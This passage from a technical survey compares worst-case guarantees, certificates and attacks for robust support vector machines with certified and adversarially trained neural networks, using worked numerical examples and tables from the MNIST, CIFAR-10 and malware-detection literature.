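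Either the bound is too loose to rank kernels, or narrow kernels mainly make the attacks weaker. The second explanation is plausible because a narrow Gaussian kernel enlarges the kind of flat region that stopped gradient descent in the early PDF experiments. Yadav and colleagues checked for this with an attack that needs no gradients and found a problem only for classifiers built on random Laplacian features. But this attack estimates the slope from small differences in the loss, so a flat score could mislead it too. Starting the search from benign examples, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be a more convincing test.

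## What worst-case guarantees do robust support vector machines offer?

A failed attack does not rule out that a better one would succeed, so a defender who wants certainty needs a proof. The literature on robust SVMs contains proofs of three different claims that are easy to confuse.

A bound on the worst-case training loss limits how high the combined hinge loss of the training examples can go under any permitted change to them. A certificate guarantees that no permitted change to one given input, such as an email that has just arrived, would alter the label the classifier assigns to it. A bound on robust error limits the share of future inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the worst permitted change.

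A bound on training loss gives a weaker guarantee than certificates for individual points, as the malicious points (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) from the earlier sections show. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.5, their worst-case losses add up to 1.2. A misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the bound guarantees that at most one of the three can be misclassified. The certificates guarantee that none can be, because the points are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 away from the boundary, all more than 0.5. Both guarantees apply only to these three points.

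Min–max training bounds the training loss by design. The robust hinge loss gives this bound for a per-sample budget, and Xu and colleagues' theorem gives it for a total budget. Globerson and Roweis give a bound for deleted features, and Zhou and colleagues give bounds for their two attack models. For kernel SVMs, adv-SVM gives an upper bound on the loss. Sec-SVM, attack-aware feature selection and retraining on simulated attacks give no such bound, because their training objectives do not include an exact worst case.

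A certificate depends on the trained classifier, not on how it was trained, so anyone who has the weights can compute one, even for an ordinary SVM. Robust training only helps to make the certified distances larger. Bounds on robust error are rarer, but Dekel and colleagues proved one for deleted features.

### Linear machines: one norm and one division

For a linear SVM, the distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖\* from the first section is already a certificate, because no smaller change can reach the boundary. It is also the largest distance that can be certified, because some change of that size does reach the boundary.

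The defender computes ‖w‖\* once, in a single pass through the weights. Certifying each input then takes only its score and one division. The defender can also certify inputs under other attack models if the largest possible drop in the score is easy to calculate. For example, deleting the most valuable feature of (1, 1) leaves a score of 0.6, so the point is certified against one deletion but not against two, which would leave a score of zero.

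Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the version for more than two classes. Each class j has its own weights wⱼ, and the class with the highest score wins. If class c wins, the smallest change that alters the decision has size

the minimum over j ≠ c of (w_c − wⱼ)·x / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖\*

A linear support vector machine with three classes, whose weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), gives the input (2, 1) scores of 2, 1 and −3, so it predicts the first class. In the Euclidean norm, the input is 1/1.41 = 0.71 from the boundary with the second class and 5/2.24 = 2.24 from the boundary with the third. The certificate is the smaller distance, 0.71, and no perturbation smaller than this can change the prediction.

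A certificate proves that the classifier's label stays the same within a given distance of an input, but that label may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label can be certified for every input at every distance. Published shares of certified inputs therefore mean little unless they count only correctly classified inputs.

### A certificate from the length of w

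A kernel SVM is linear in kernel space, so a similar argument works there. Changing x to x + δ changes the score by w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)), which is at most ‖w‖ times the distance that the image moves. For a Gaussian kernel, the displacement formula gives that distance, so a change of Euclidean length r cannot alter the label as long as

‖w‖ √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)) < |f(x)|

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

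r = √(−ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖w‖²)) / γ)

Suppose ‖w‖ = 5, the score f(x) is 1 and γ = 0.5. Then f(x)²/(2‖w‖²) = 1/50 = 0.02, and −ln(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.0202. Dividing by γ and taking the square root gives about 0.20, so no Euclidean change shorter than that can change the predicted label.

The length of w can be computed from the trained model as ‖w‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). This sum over all pairs of support vectors is computed once, and each new input then needs only its score. If the score in the example rises to 2, the certified radius doubles to about 0.41. If ‖w‖ rises to 10 instead, the radius halves to about 0.10. A training method that shortens w without lowering the scores therefore increases the certified radius.

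Without an offset, the formula also cannot certify a radius above 0.83/√γ, however far the input is from the boundary. This is because every input maps to a feature vector of length 1, so the score cannot exceed ‖w‖. At γ = 0.5, the limit is 1.18.

### Using the slope near the input

The length of w limits how fast the score f(x) can change anywhere, but an attacker with a small budget can only reach points near the original input x, so Hein and Andriushchenko use only the slopes in that neighbourhood. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance everywhere within R of x, then no change smaller than both |f(x)|/L and R can alter the label. A larger R covers more changes but may include steeper slopes, so they choose the R that gives the largest certified distance. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the certified distance is the exact distance from x to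 the decision boundary.

With a Gaussian kernel, the steepest slope in the neighbourhood has no simple formula. The squared slope is a sum with one term for each pair of training points, so Hein and Andriushchenko find an upper limit for each term and add up the limits. They call the result "not very tight", because the terms do not all reach their limits at the same place.

In the one-feature example from the previous section, the malicious point 2 is exactly 1 away from the boundary. The length of w certifies a distance of 0.53, and Hein and Andriushchenko's formula increases this to 0.60. Using the true steepest slope in the neighbourhood would increase it to 0.72.

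This modest improvement takes much more computation. With 10,000 support vectors, the calculation involves about 50 million pairs for every input and every candidate R. The published kernel formula also covers only Euclidean changes.

Hein and Andriushchenko also train classifiers to have larger certificates, by penalising differences between the slopes of the class scores. They report that this increased both the certified distances and the size of the changes that actual attacks needed, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, their kernel classifiers were not SVMs, because they used cross-entropy instead of the hinge loss.

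### Sending a whole set of inputs through the kernel

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, instead use abstract interpretation, a technique from methods for proving that software is correct. Their tool, SAVer, uses it to evaluate the score formula on all permitted inputs at once.

In its simplest form, SAVer replaces each pixel value with an interval. If the attacker can change a pixel of 0.50 by up to 0.03, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.53. SAVer then evaluates the kernel formula on these intervals, which produces an interval containing every score the attacker can reach. If this interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the input has a certificate. If it contains zero, the result is inconclusive.

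Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide because it treats each occurrence of the same feature in a formula as independent. For example, if an input has one feature between 1.5 and 2.5, the malicious support vectors are at 1 and 3, and γ = 1, then each kernel value can fall to 0.11, and interval arithmetic gives 0.21 as the lowest possible sum. The true minimum is 0.74, because an input that moves away from one support vector moves towards the other.

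SAVer therefore also uses reduced affine forms, which represent a quantity as

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ

where every ε lies between −1 and 1. The symbol εⱼ stands for the change to pixel j wherever that pixel appears, so its effects can cancel. The last symbol, εᵣ, collects the errors from steps that are not linear, such as squaring. Having only one such symbol keeps the expression short, however many support vectors there are.

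Ranzato and Zanella compare intervals and affine forms on an SVM with two features, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. Both features can change by up to 1. Intervals place the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which does not settle its sign. Affine forms place it between 0.20 and 3.07, which certifies the prediction. Affine forms are not always better. In another example, intervals give a range from −4 to 16 and affine forms give one from −6 to 14. SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap, here −4 to 14. It also rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so that rounding errors cannot produce a false certificate.

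For a linear SVM with two classes, intervals alone are enough to determine exactly whether an altered image can reach or cross the boundary. The lowest score comes from setting each pixel to one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its weight. If the check fails, those pixel values form such an image.

This exactness disappears with more classes. To recognise ten digits, the SVMs in these tests consist of 45 two-class classifiers that vote. SAVer checks each classifier separately, then works out the fewest and most votes each class could receive. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two permitted inputs. On both inputs, the first class wins with three votes and the fifth class gets two. But the fifth class gets its votes from different classifiers on each input, so SAVer calculates that it could receive up to four. SAVer therefore cannot certify the label, even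 though neither input changes it.

### What the verifier certified

Ranzato and Zanella tested SVMs on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Each dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 784 pixels whose values range from 0 to 1. They left out the test images that the SVMs misclassified. On MNIST, the share left out ranged from about 3% for polynomial and Gaussian kernels to 7% for linear ones.

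The Gaussian kernel had the largest share of certified images. The table shows the results for the first 100 MNIST test images, a subset chosen to match published results for neural networks. The attacker can change every pixel by up to the stated amount.

| Largest change per pixel | Polynomial kernel, degree 9 | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.015 | 98.9% | 100% |
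| 0.020 | 97.8% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 97.8% | 100% |
| 0.030 | 96.7% | 100% |

A change of 0.030 is about 8 of the 255 grey levels in a typical image file. A share of 98.9% is impossible with exactly 100 images, but the polynomial results fit one, two and three uncertified images out of about 90, presumably because misclassified images were removed first.

Interval checks took a few milliseconds per image. Affine forms took longer, but never more than half a second. The time grows with the number of support vectors.

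The certified share on the larger test set fell when Ranzato and Zanella trained the SVM on more images. They suspect overfitting, but another possible reason is that more training data usually mean more support vectors, each of which adds some error to the affine form. An uncertified image may or may not have a harmful change within the bound, so SAVer's results cannot show whether the classifier is fragile or the calculation is loose.

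A successor, SDVer, suggests that looseness did matter for Gaussian kernels. In *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) write the SVM as a small neural network whose layers are the kernel's operations. They then look for the lowest score in favour of the predicted label. This is hard because each layer's output must equal the next layer's input. SDVer allows mismatches but adds them to the score, each scaled by a multiplier, so the problem splits into many small ones that are easy to solve. For any multipliers, the solution is at most the true lowest score. If it is above zero, SDVer certifies the input. Otherwise, it adjusts the multipliers and tries again.

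Liu and colleagues compared SAVer and SDVer on two-class SVMs that separated 0 from 1, 4 from 9, ankle boots from bags, and shirts from coats. They used the first 100 test images for each pair and the same SVM settings as Ranzato and Zanella. Both tools certified the same share of images for linear kernels, as expected, because SAVer is exact for those kernels. SDVer certified the same share or slightly more for polynomial kernels and clearly more for Gaussian ones.

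SDVer can be slow because it may make up to about ten million updates, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is no faster than SAVer. It also handles only two classes. A defender with a large test set would do best to run SAVer first and use SDVer on the images that remain uncertified.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A certificate gives a lower limit on the change an attacker needs, a successful attack gives an upper limit, and a failed attack gives neither. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) provides an unusually clear example, because it reports two kinds of attack on the same Gaussian-kernel SVMs.

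They first used ordinary gradient descent with at most 30 steps, since more steps would have changed the images too visibly. To turn a 3 into a 4 in a two-class SVM, the attack depended strongly on the kernel's γ:

| γ | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success, 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
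| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

With a large γ, which makes the kernel narrow, the score is almost flat between the classes, so gradient descent can get stuck or even move away from the boundary. These failed attacks can make a narrow kernel look like an excellent defence in this table, which also shows no loss of accuracy.

SVMs with ten classes also appeared robust. At γ = 0.5, gradient descent fooled two such models on only 24.4% and 23.7% of images. It lowers the score of the current class but often lowers the runner-up's score too, leaving their order unchanged. Han and Rubinstein then followed the gradient of the ratio between the two scores. This attack succeeded on every image they tried, in all five models with γ = 0.5. The average total change to the pixels was about 18, roughly the same as when the older attack succeeded, so the older attack had failed to find harmful changes of similar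 size.

The ratio attack works poorly on USPS, another collection of digits, because the runner-up's score is negative. It still succeeded 71.2% of the time there, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent. The attack does not apply to two-class SVMs, because one class's score is always the negative of the other's, so the ratio never changes.

Nothing therefore directly refutes the 5.3% in the table. Still, a change that turns each 3 into a "4" certainly exists, because the score must cross zero if one gradually blends the image into a training image that the SVM recognises as a 4. The size of the smallest such change is unknown, and only a certificate can give a lower limit for it. The results for ten classes make it likely that narrow kernels mainly hinder the attack, which was one of the two explanations in the previous section for Yadav and colleagues' results.

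### From certificates to unseen inputs

The easiest way to bound robust error is to count how many test inputs can be certified. The defender draws n fresh inputs from the same source as future ones and tries to certify each correctly classified input. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It implies, with 95% confidence, that the robust error is at most the share of inputs left uncertified, including all misclassified ones, plus √(ln 20/(2n)). For 10,000 inputs, the extra term is 1.2 percentage points. The defender must not have used these inputs for training or for choosing settings.

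Small test sets leave more room for error. If a verifier certifies all 90 correctly classified images in a test set, as SAVer apparently did for the Gaussian kernel, up to about 3% of correctly classified images in general could still be vulnerable at the same level of confidence.

One can also derive a bound from the training data for a linear classifier. It needs the following assumptions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from the distribution that also produces future inputs, before the attacker changes them.
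- No input is longer than R in the Euclidean norm.
- The classifier has no offset, and the length of w is at most B, a limit set before training.
- The attacker can change each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

robust error ≤ average capped loss + B(2R + ε)/√n + √(ln(1/η)/(2n))

The capped loss on a training example is the robust hinge loss or 1, whichever is smaller. The average capped loss over the training set is at least the share of training examples that the attacker can get misclassified.

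The middle term allows for overfitting. Its derivation uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can match random signs assigned to the training examples. Here, the margins after the attack, y w·x − ε‖w‖₂, are compared with the signs. The average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n, so the inputs contribute at most BR/√n and the attacker at most Bε/(2√n). The general theorem doubles their sum.

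With n = 10,000, R = 1, B = 5 and ε = 0.1, the middle term is 0.105, and at 95% confidence the last term is 0.012. The robust error on unseen inputs is therefore at most 11.7 percentage points above the average capped loss, and the attacker accounts for 0.5 of those points. If the attacker can instead change each of 784 pixels by 0.1, the attacker's part of the middle term grows by a factor of √784 = 28, to 14 points. Defending against many simultaneous pixel changes therefore requires far more training data, unless training also limits the sum of the absolute weights.

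The same formula applies to a Gaussian-kernel SVM without an offset when the attacker moves the images of data points in kernel space. In this case, R = 1, and the radius of the kernel-space ball replaces ε.

### When no linear classifier can be robust

These bounds can guarantee little if the classes are hard to separate. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a limit that applies to every linear classifier, however one trains it. They measure robustness as the average Euclidean distance from an input to the boundary. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has no offset, then

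average distance ≤ ½ × (distance between the class means) + 2M × (error rate)

where M is the length of the longest possible input. A slightly longer formula covers unequal classes and classifiers with an offset.

The proof uses the signed distance y f(x)/‖w‖₂, which is an input's distance to the boundary if the input is correctly classified and minus that distance if it is misclassified. The average signed distance over both classes is at most half the distance between the class means. Replacing signed distances with actual distances adds twice the distance of each misclassified input, and each of those distances is at most M.

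An accurate classifier therefore cannot be robust if the class means are close together. The error term allows less accurate classifiers to be more robust, which makes sense because an attacker cannot change the output of a classifier that ignores its input.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with small square images that each contain a vertical or horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by brightness, but on images of 2 × 2 pixels with a brightness difference of 0.1 per pixel, a change of length 0.1 fools it. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71.

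They also trained SVMs to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, and aeroplanes from cars. All images had length 1. The last row shows the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class.

| | 4s and 5s | Aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a linear classifier without errors | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Polynomial SVM, degree 3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian SVM, narrower kernel | 0.32 | 0.06 |
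| Distance to the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The linear SVM misclassified 7% of the digits in the test set. Robust training might increase its average distance of 0.08, but no error-free linear classifier could exceed 0.14, about a fifth of the distance between images of the two digits. The limit is lower for the photos.

The Gaussian SVM looks much better on the digits, and Fawzi and colleagues conclude that more flexible classifiers tend to be more robust. But for curved boundaries, they estimate distances with a search that may miss the smallest change, so the true distances could be lower. Han and Rubinstein's results are a reason for caution, particularly because the narrower Gaussian kernel had the higher figure here too.

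Tests with random noise are even less informative than tests with weak attacks. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than the smallest change an attacker needs, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. For the 4s and 5s, the linear SVM withstood random noise of length 0.97, about twelve times the length of that smallest change.

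### What no guarantee covers

A guarantee covers only changes within its bound. SAVer's certificates for changes of up to 0.030 per pixel do not apply if an attacker turns a single pixel white. Ranzato and Zanella therefore also tested an attacker who can change the pixels in a frame around the image by any amount. The share of images certified was much lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, because clothes often reach the edge of the image and digits rarely do.

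A certificate in one norm can guarantee very little in another. The kernel example above is certified against Euclidean changes of up to 0.20. In an image with 784 pixels, an equal change to every pixel is within that limit only if it is at most 0.20/√784 ≈ 0.007, which is less than two grey levels. Conversely, a certificate for changes of up to 0.030 to every pixel guarantees protection against all Euclidean changes only up to a length of 0.030, because the attacker could put the whole change into one pixel.

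A change to a real object can also look small to a person but be large in the input features. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns black pixels white along every stroke, which is far outside SAVer's bound, although anyone can still read the digit. The same problem arises with the side-effect features in the Android tests, because a certificate counts changed features rather than edits to the app. If a flaw in the feature extraction hides malicious content, the features do not describe the file, and a certificate for them may guarantee that the wrong label is stable.

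## How do the results compare with defences for neural networks?

Robust SVMs and adversarially trained neural networks solve the same kind of min–max problem. A neural network passes an input through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training networks by solving

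minimise over θ: the average over the training examples of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ

where θ stands for all the network's weights and L is the loss. With a linear score and the hinge loss, this is robust SVM training with a per-sample budget and no regulariser. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them in 1939.

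### An exact maximum and an approximate one

For a linear SVM, the robust hinge loss gives the inner maximum exactly. No such formula exists for a network, whose loss can have many local maxima around a single input. Mądry and colleagues search for a high one with projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack used to test adv-SVM, starting at a random point within the bound. They then update the network's weights with the gradient at the altered input. According to Danskin's theorem, this is a sound way to reduce the worst-case loss if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for their networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

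To check the search, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images. The final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. The clustered losses are good evidence that PGD is a strong attack, but they don't rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

A neural network's measured accuracy under attack depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches for inputs that fool it. One defended network for the MNIST digits kept 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step search from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100-step searches from 20 starting points. For a linear SVM, more searching would not lower the measured accuracy, because the formula already gives the worst case.

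Robust training of a linear SVM minimises the exact worst-case loss on the training data. Wu and colleagues minimise an upper bound on this loss, because their kernel-space ball covers more than an attacker can reach. Adversarial training of a neural network minimises a lower bound, the loss under the best attack found, so even a loss near zero would not certify that the training examples are safe.

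Networks also need to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every input the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Robust SVMs fail in the same way when the budget is too large and the solution becomes w = 0. Adding units to a network solves the problem by letting the boundary bend around the permitted regions, but the boundary of a linear SVM cannot bend.

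### A penalty inside the loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how adversarial training differs from a plain penalty on the weights. Their model was logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with the smooth loss ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

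ln(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The formula in their paper multiplies the penalty by y, which would reward large weights on examples of class −1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, a reply from 2018, points out this asymmetry.

The penalty is inside the loss, so it has less effect on examples that the model classifies confidently. With the weights (0.6, 0.8) from the running example and ε = 0.25, the penalty is 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35. For an input with a score of 1.4 on the correct side, the attack raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.30. For an input with a score of 10, it raises the loss by only 0.00002. A plain weight penalty with the same coefficient adds 0.35 in both cases.

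Adversarial training differs from a plain weight penalty in the way a per-sample budget differs from a total budget, a distinction the SVM literature had already worked out. Goodfellow and colleagues call the plain penalty more pessimistic because it does not switch off when the margin is good. They found a large gap between the two in a neural network. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on MNIST, but a plain penalty on the first layer's weights was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, leaving more than 5% error on the training data.

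*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) defends the plain penalty, at least for logistic regression. It argues that a penalty that never switches off does no harm if its coefficient is tuned carefully, whereas adversarial training artificially widens the margin and risks overfitting. The two methods can behave alike for a linear model on noisy data, as the wine-quality experiment suggested, but the plain penalty does not set a fixed perturbation size that each input can withstand.

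### Certificates from bounds on each layer

Certifying a network's label for an input means showing that the correct class keeps the highest score after every permitted change. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard for networks in general. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the simplest approximation, interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. SAVer does the same with the kernel formula of an SVM. Suppose an input feature x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, x − 0.3), and the score is the first minus the second minus 0.2. The first unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so the bounds on the score are −0.1 and 0.3. These bounds don't determine the score's sign, although the score is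 always 0.1.

Convex relaxations are tighter. For example, if the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation lets the output be anything between max(0, z) and (z + 1)/2. A linear program then finds the lowest score the relaxation allows. This cannot be higher than the true lowest score, so a positive result is a certificate. A complete verifier also splits the problem into cases, with each uncertain ReLU either on or off. This eventually settles every input, but 30 uncertain units can produce about a billion cases. State-of-the-art verifiers use relaxations to discard most of the cases early.

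Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are usually hard to certify, so researchers train networks to be easier to verify. The obvious approach is to minimise the upper limit on the loss given by interval bounds. This makes certification easier but lowers ordinary accuracy. Tighter relaxations surprisingly give worse results in training, possibly because they make the optimisation harder. The best recent methods for ReLU networks therefore combine an adversarial loss with a loss from interval bounds. Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with one that trains their network to give an altered image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the original. They certified up to 5.4 percentage points more images by matching these probabilities than by matching the teacher's internal features.

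### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p > ½, then no Euclidean change smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

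The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network's answer on a single copy. It also holds only at a chosen confidence level, because p must be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence is about 1.2. Raising it to 1.9 takes 100,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make smoothing practical on small devices, but still reports tests with sample sizes of 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi and 100,000 on a more powerful board.

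Smoothing works with any classifier, and its certificate can be exact for a linear SVM. Noise gives the SVM's score a normal distribution with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. When f(x) is positive, the probability of a positive label is therefore Φ(f(x)/(σ‖w‖₂)), and the formula gives f(x)/‖w‖₂, the distance to the boundary. This is 1.4 for the point (1, 1) in the running example. For the SVM, this distance can be computed directly with one division, while smoothing needs many thousands of evaluations to approach it.

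### Limiting how fast a network's scores can change

Lipschitz-based networks have the certificate most similar to the SVM's. Their designers limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no layer increases Euclidean distances, neither does the whole network. The difference between two class scores can then change by at most √2 times the length of the change to the input. If the winning class leads by 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 can alter the label. Certifying a new input takes only one pass through the network.

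The limit on stretching plays the same role as ‖w‖ in an SVM, but it constrains what the network can learn. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that two earlier Lipschitz networks, AOL and SLL, correctly classify 71.6% and 73.3% of unattacked photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. LipNeXt scales such networks to as many as a billion weights and improves on both. With extra training data, however, making its networks larger raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

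*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned leaders on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Methods based on interval bounds remain competitive for smaller changes, although the extra teacher network adds computation.

### What the image results allow one to compare

Wu and colleagues attacked several SVMs under identical conditions but did not include a neural network. The table lists their PGD results alongside figures for networks. Unless marked otherwise in the table, "certified" means the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and can certify. HyCAS is the smoothing-based method of *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). Its radii and those of the Lipschitz networks are Euclidean, by the field's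 convention.

| Classifier | Task | Bound on the change | No attack | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel SVM | CIFAR-10, cars and trucks | 8/255 per pixel | 75.7% | 63.3% | – |
| adv-SVM | CIFAR-10, cars and trucks | 8/255 per pixel | 75.2% | 66.4% | – |
| Ordinary kernel SVM | CIFAR-10, dogs and horses | 8/255 per pixel | 80.7% | 65.6% | – |
| adv-SVM | CIFAR-10, dogs and horses | 8/255 per pixel | 80.6% | 67.9% | – |
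| Network of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8/255 per pixel | 87.3% | 45.8% | – |
| AOL | CIFAR-10, ten classes | Euclidean, 72/255 (0.28) | 71.6% | – | 56.4% |
| SLL | CIFAR-10, ten classes | Euclidean, 72/255 (0.28) | 73.3% | – | 55.7% |
| HyCAS | CIFAR-10, ten classes | Euclidean, 0.75 | 85.4% | – | 44.3% |
| adv-SVM | MNIST, 8 and 9 | 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 98.7% | – |
| Gaussian SVM checked with SAVer | MNIST, ten classes | 0.030 per pixel | about 97% | – | 100% of the correctly classified images among the first 100 |
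| Network of Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, ten classes | 0.3 per pixel | 98.8% | 89.3% | – |

Adv-SVM and Mądry and colleagues' network were both tested on CIFAR-10 with the same norm and bound, but the SVM classifies images into two classes and the network into ten. Guessing would give 50% and 10% respectively, so the SVM's 66.4% under attack is not meaningfully better than the network's 45.8%.

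Without an attack, the network very probably recognises photos better than the SVMs do, even after adversarial training, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. It classifies 87.3% of photos correctly among ten classes. If it had to choose only between the true class and one other, it would still get those photos right, because the true class already has the highest score. Averaged over the ten classes, its accuracy on such two-way choices would therefore be at least 87.3%, while the SVMs reach only 75% to 81% on the two pairs in the table. The network would fall to that level only if cars, trucks, dogs and horses were unusually hard for it.

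By the same argument, the network's accuracy under attack on a two-way choice would be at least about 46%, so it could be well above the SVM's or below it. The network also learned from more photos, including cropped and mirrored copies, and was attacked with 20 steps instead of 10. Its figures date from 2017 and should not be taken as the best that networks can now do.

The MNIST results can't be compared directly because the bounds on the attacker's changes are too different. Mądry and colleagues' attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times as much as Wu and colleagues' attacker or the largest change checked with SAVer. An accuracy of 98.7% against the smaller change doesn't show how a classifier would do against the larger one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model against large changes. Their logistic regression model told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%,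 which rose to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25. At the same bound, a network that had to recognise all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. But the linear model had no robust training, and the one-step attack finds the worst possible change for a linear model but only approximates it for a network. The test therefore shows how much adversarial training can help a network, but not how a robust SVM would have done.

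The certified results for networks cannot be compared with each other unless they use the same norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* certifies about 76% of CIFAR-10 photos against changes that sum to at most 3.0 across a photo's 3,072 pixel values. That certificate covers all Euclidean changes only up to 3.0/√3072 = 0.054, whereas HyCAS certifies 44.3% of photos at a Euclidean distance of 0.75. HyCAS's certificate, in turn, covers an equal change to every pixel value only up to about 3.5/255, less than half the bound in the PGD tests.

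The distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured for SVMs on aeroplanes and cars can't be compared directly with the networks' radii either. Fawzi and colleagues rescaled every image to length 1, whereas the networks' radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. A fair test would require training a robust SVM and a certified network on the same classes and reporting certified accuracy at the same radius.

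Some networks also take more computation to certify than others. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method, GENELLIPS, is 9 to 12 times faster than certification with diffusion models, which are networks that remove noise from images. GENELLIPS performs best among the compared methods on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radii from 0.25 to 1.0, but the diffusion-based methods remain better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos.

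### Attacking a network and its matching SVM

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) ran the same attack on neural networks and SVMs, pairing each network with an SVM that uses the network's neural tangent kernel. This kernel treats two inputs as similar if a small adjustment to the network's weights would affect both outputs in a similar way. The attack used seven PGD steps and could change every feature by a limited amount. The study tested each model on inputs altered to fool it and on inputs altered to fool the other model.

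Unlike in the usual comparison between SVMs and networks, the SVM here takes its kernel from the network, so it benefits from whatever the network has learned about images. It also has no robust training. The purpose was to test whether the SVM approximates the network accurately, and earlier work by Tsilivis and Kempe gives reason to doubt that it does. They compared the best one-step attack on the kernel machine for an infinitely wide network with the attack on a real network, and found that the directions of the two attacks differed more as training went on. A robustness result for such a kernel SVM therefore may not hold for the network it approximates.

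### Malware detection

Malware detection would be a fairer test for SVMs, because the detectors start from features that experts have designed. A network therefore gains less from learning its own features than it does with raw pixels. The early PDF experiment tested SVMs and networks on the same keyword counts, but neither had a defence, so its results do not show how robust SVMs compare with robust networks.

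The resistance of Herzog and colleagues' monotone network to five families of attack also can't be compared with Sec-SVM's result of fifteen changes, because the apps and the attacks differed.

The guarantees are easier to compare than the detection rates. A linear SVM with no negative weights has the same protection against added features as the monotone network. The network could still be the better detector if it can use combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. Showing this would require training both on the same apps and features, setting both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, and attacking the real programs.

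### Adversarial training can lead back to an SVM

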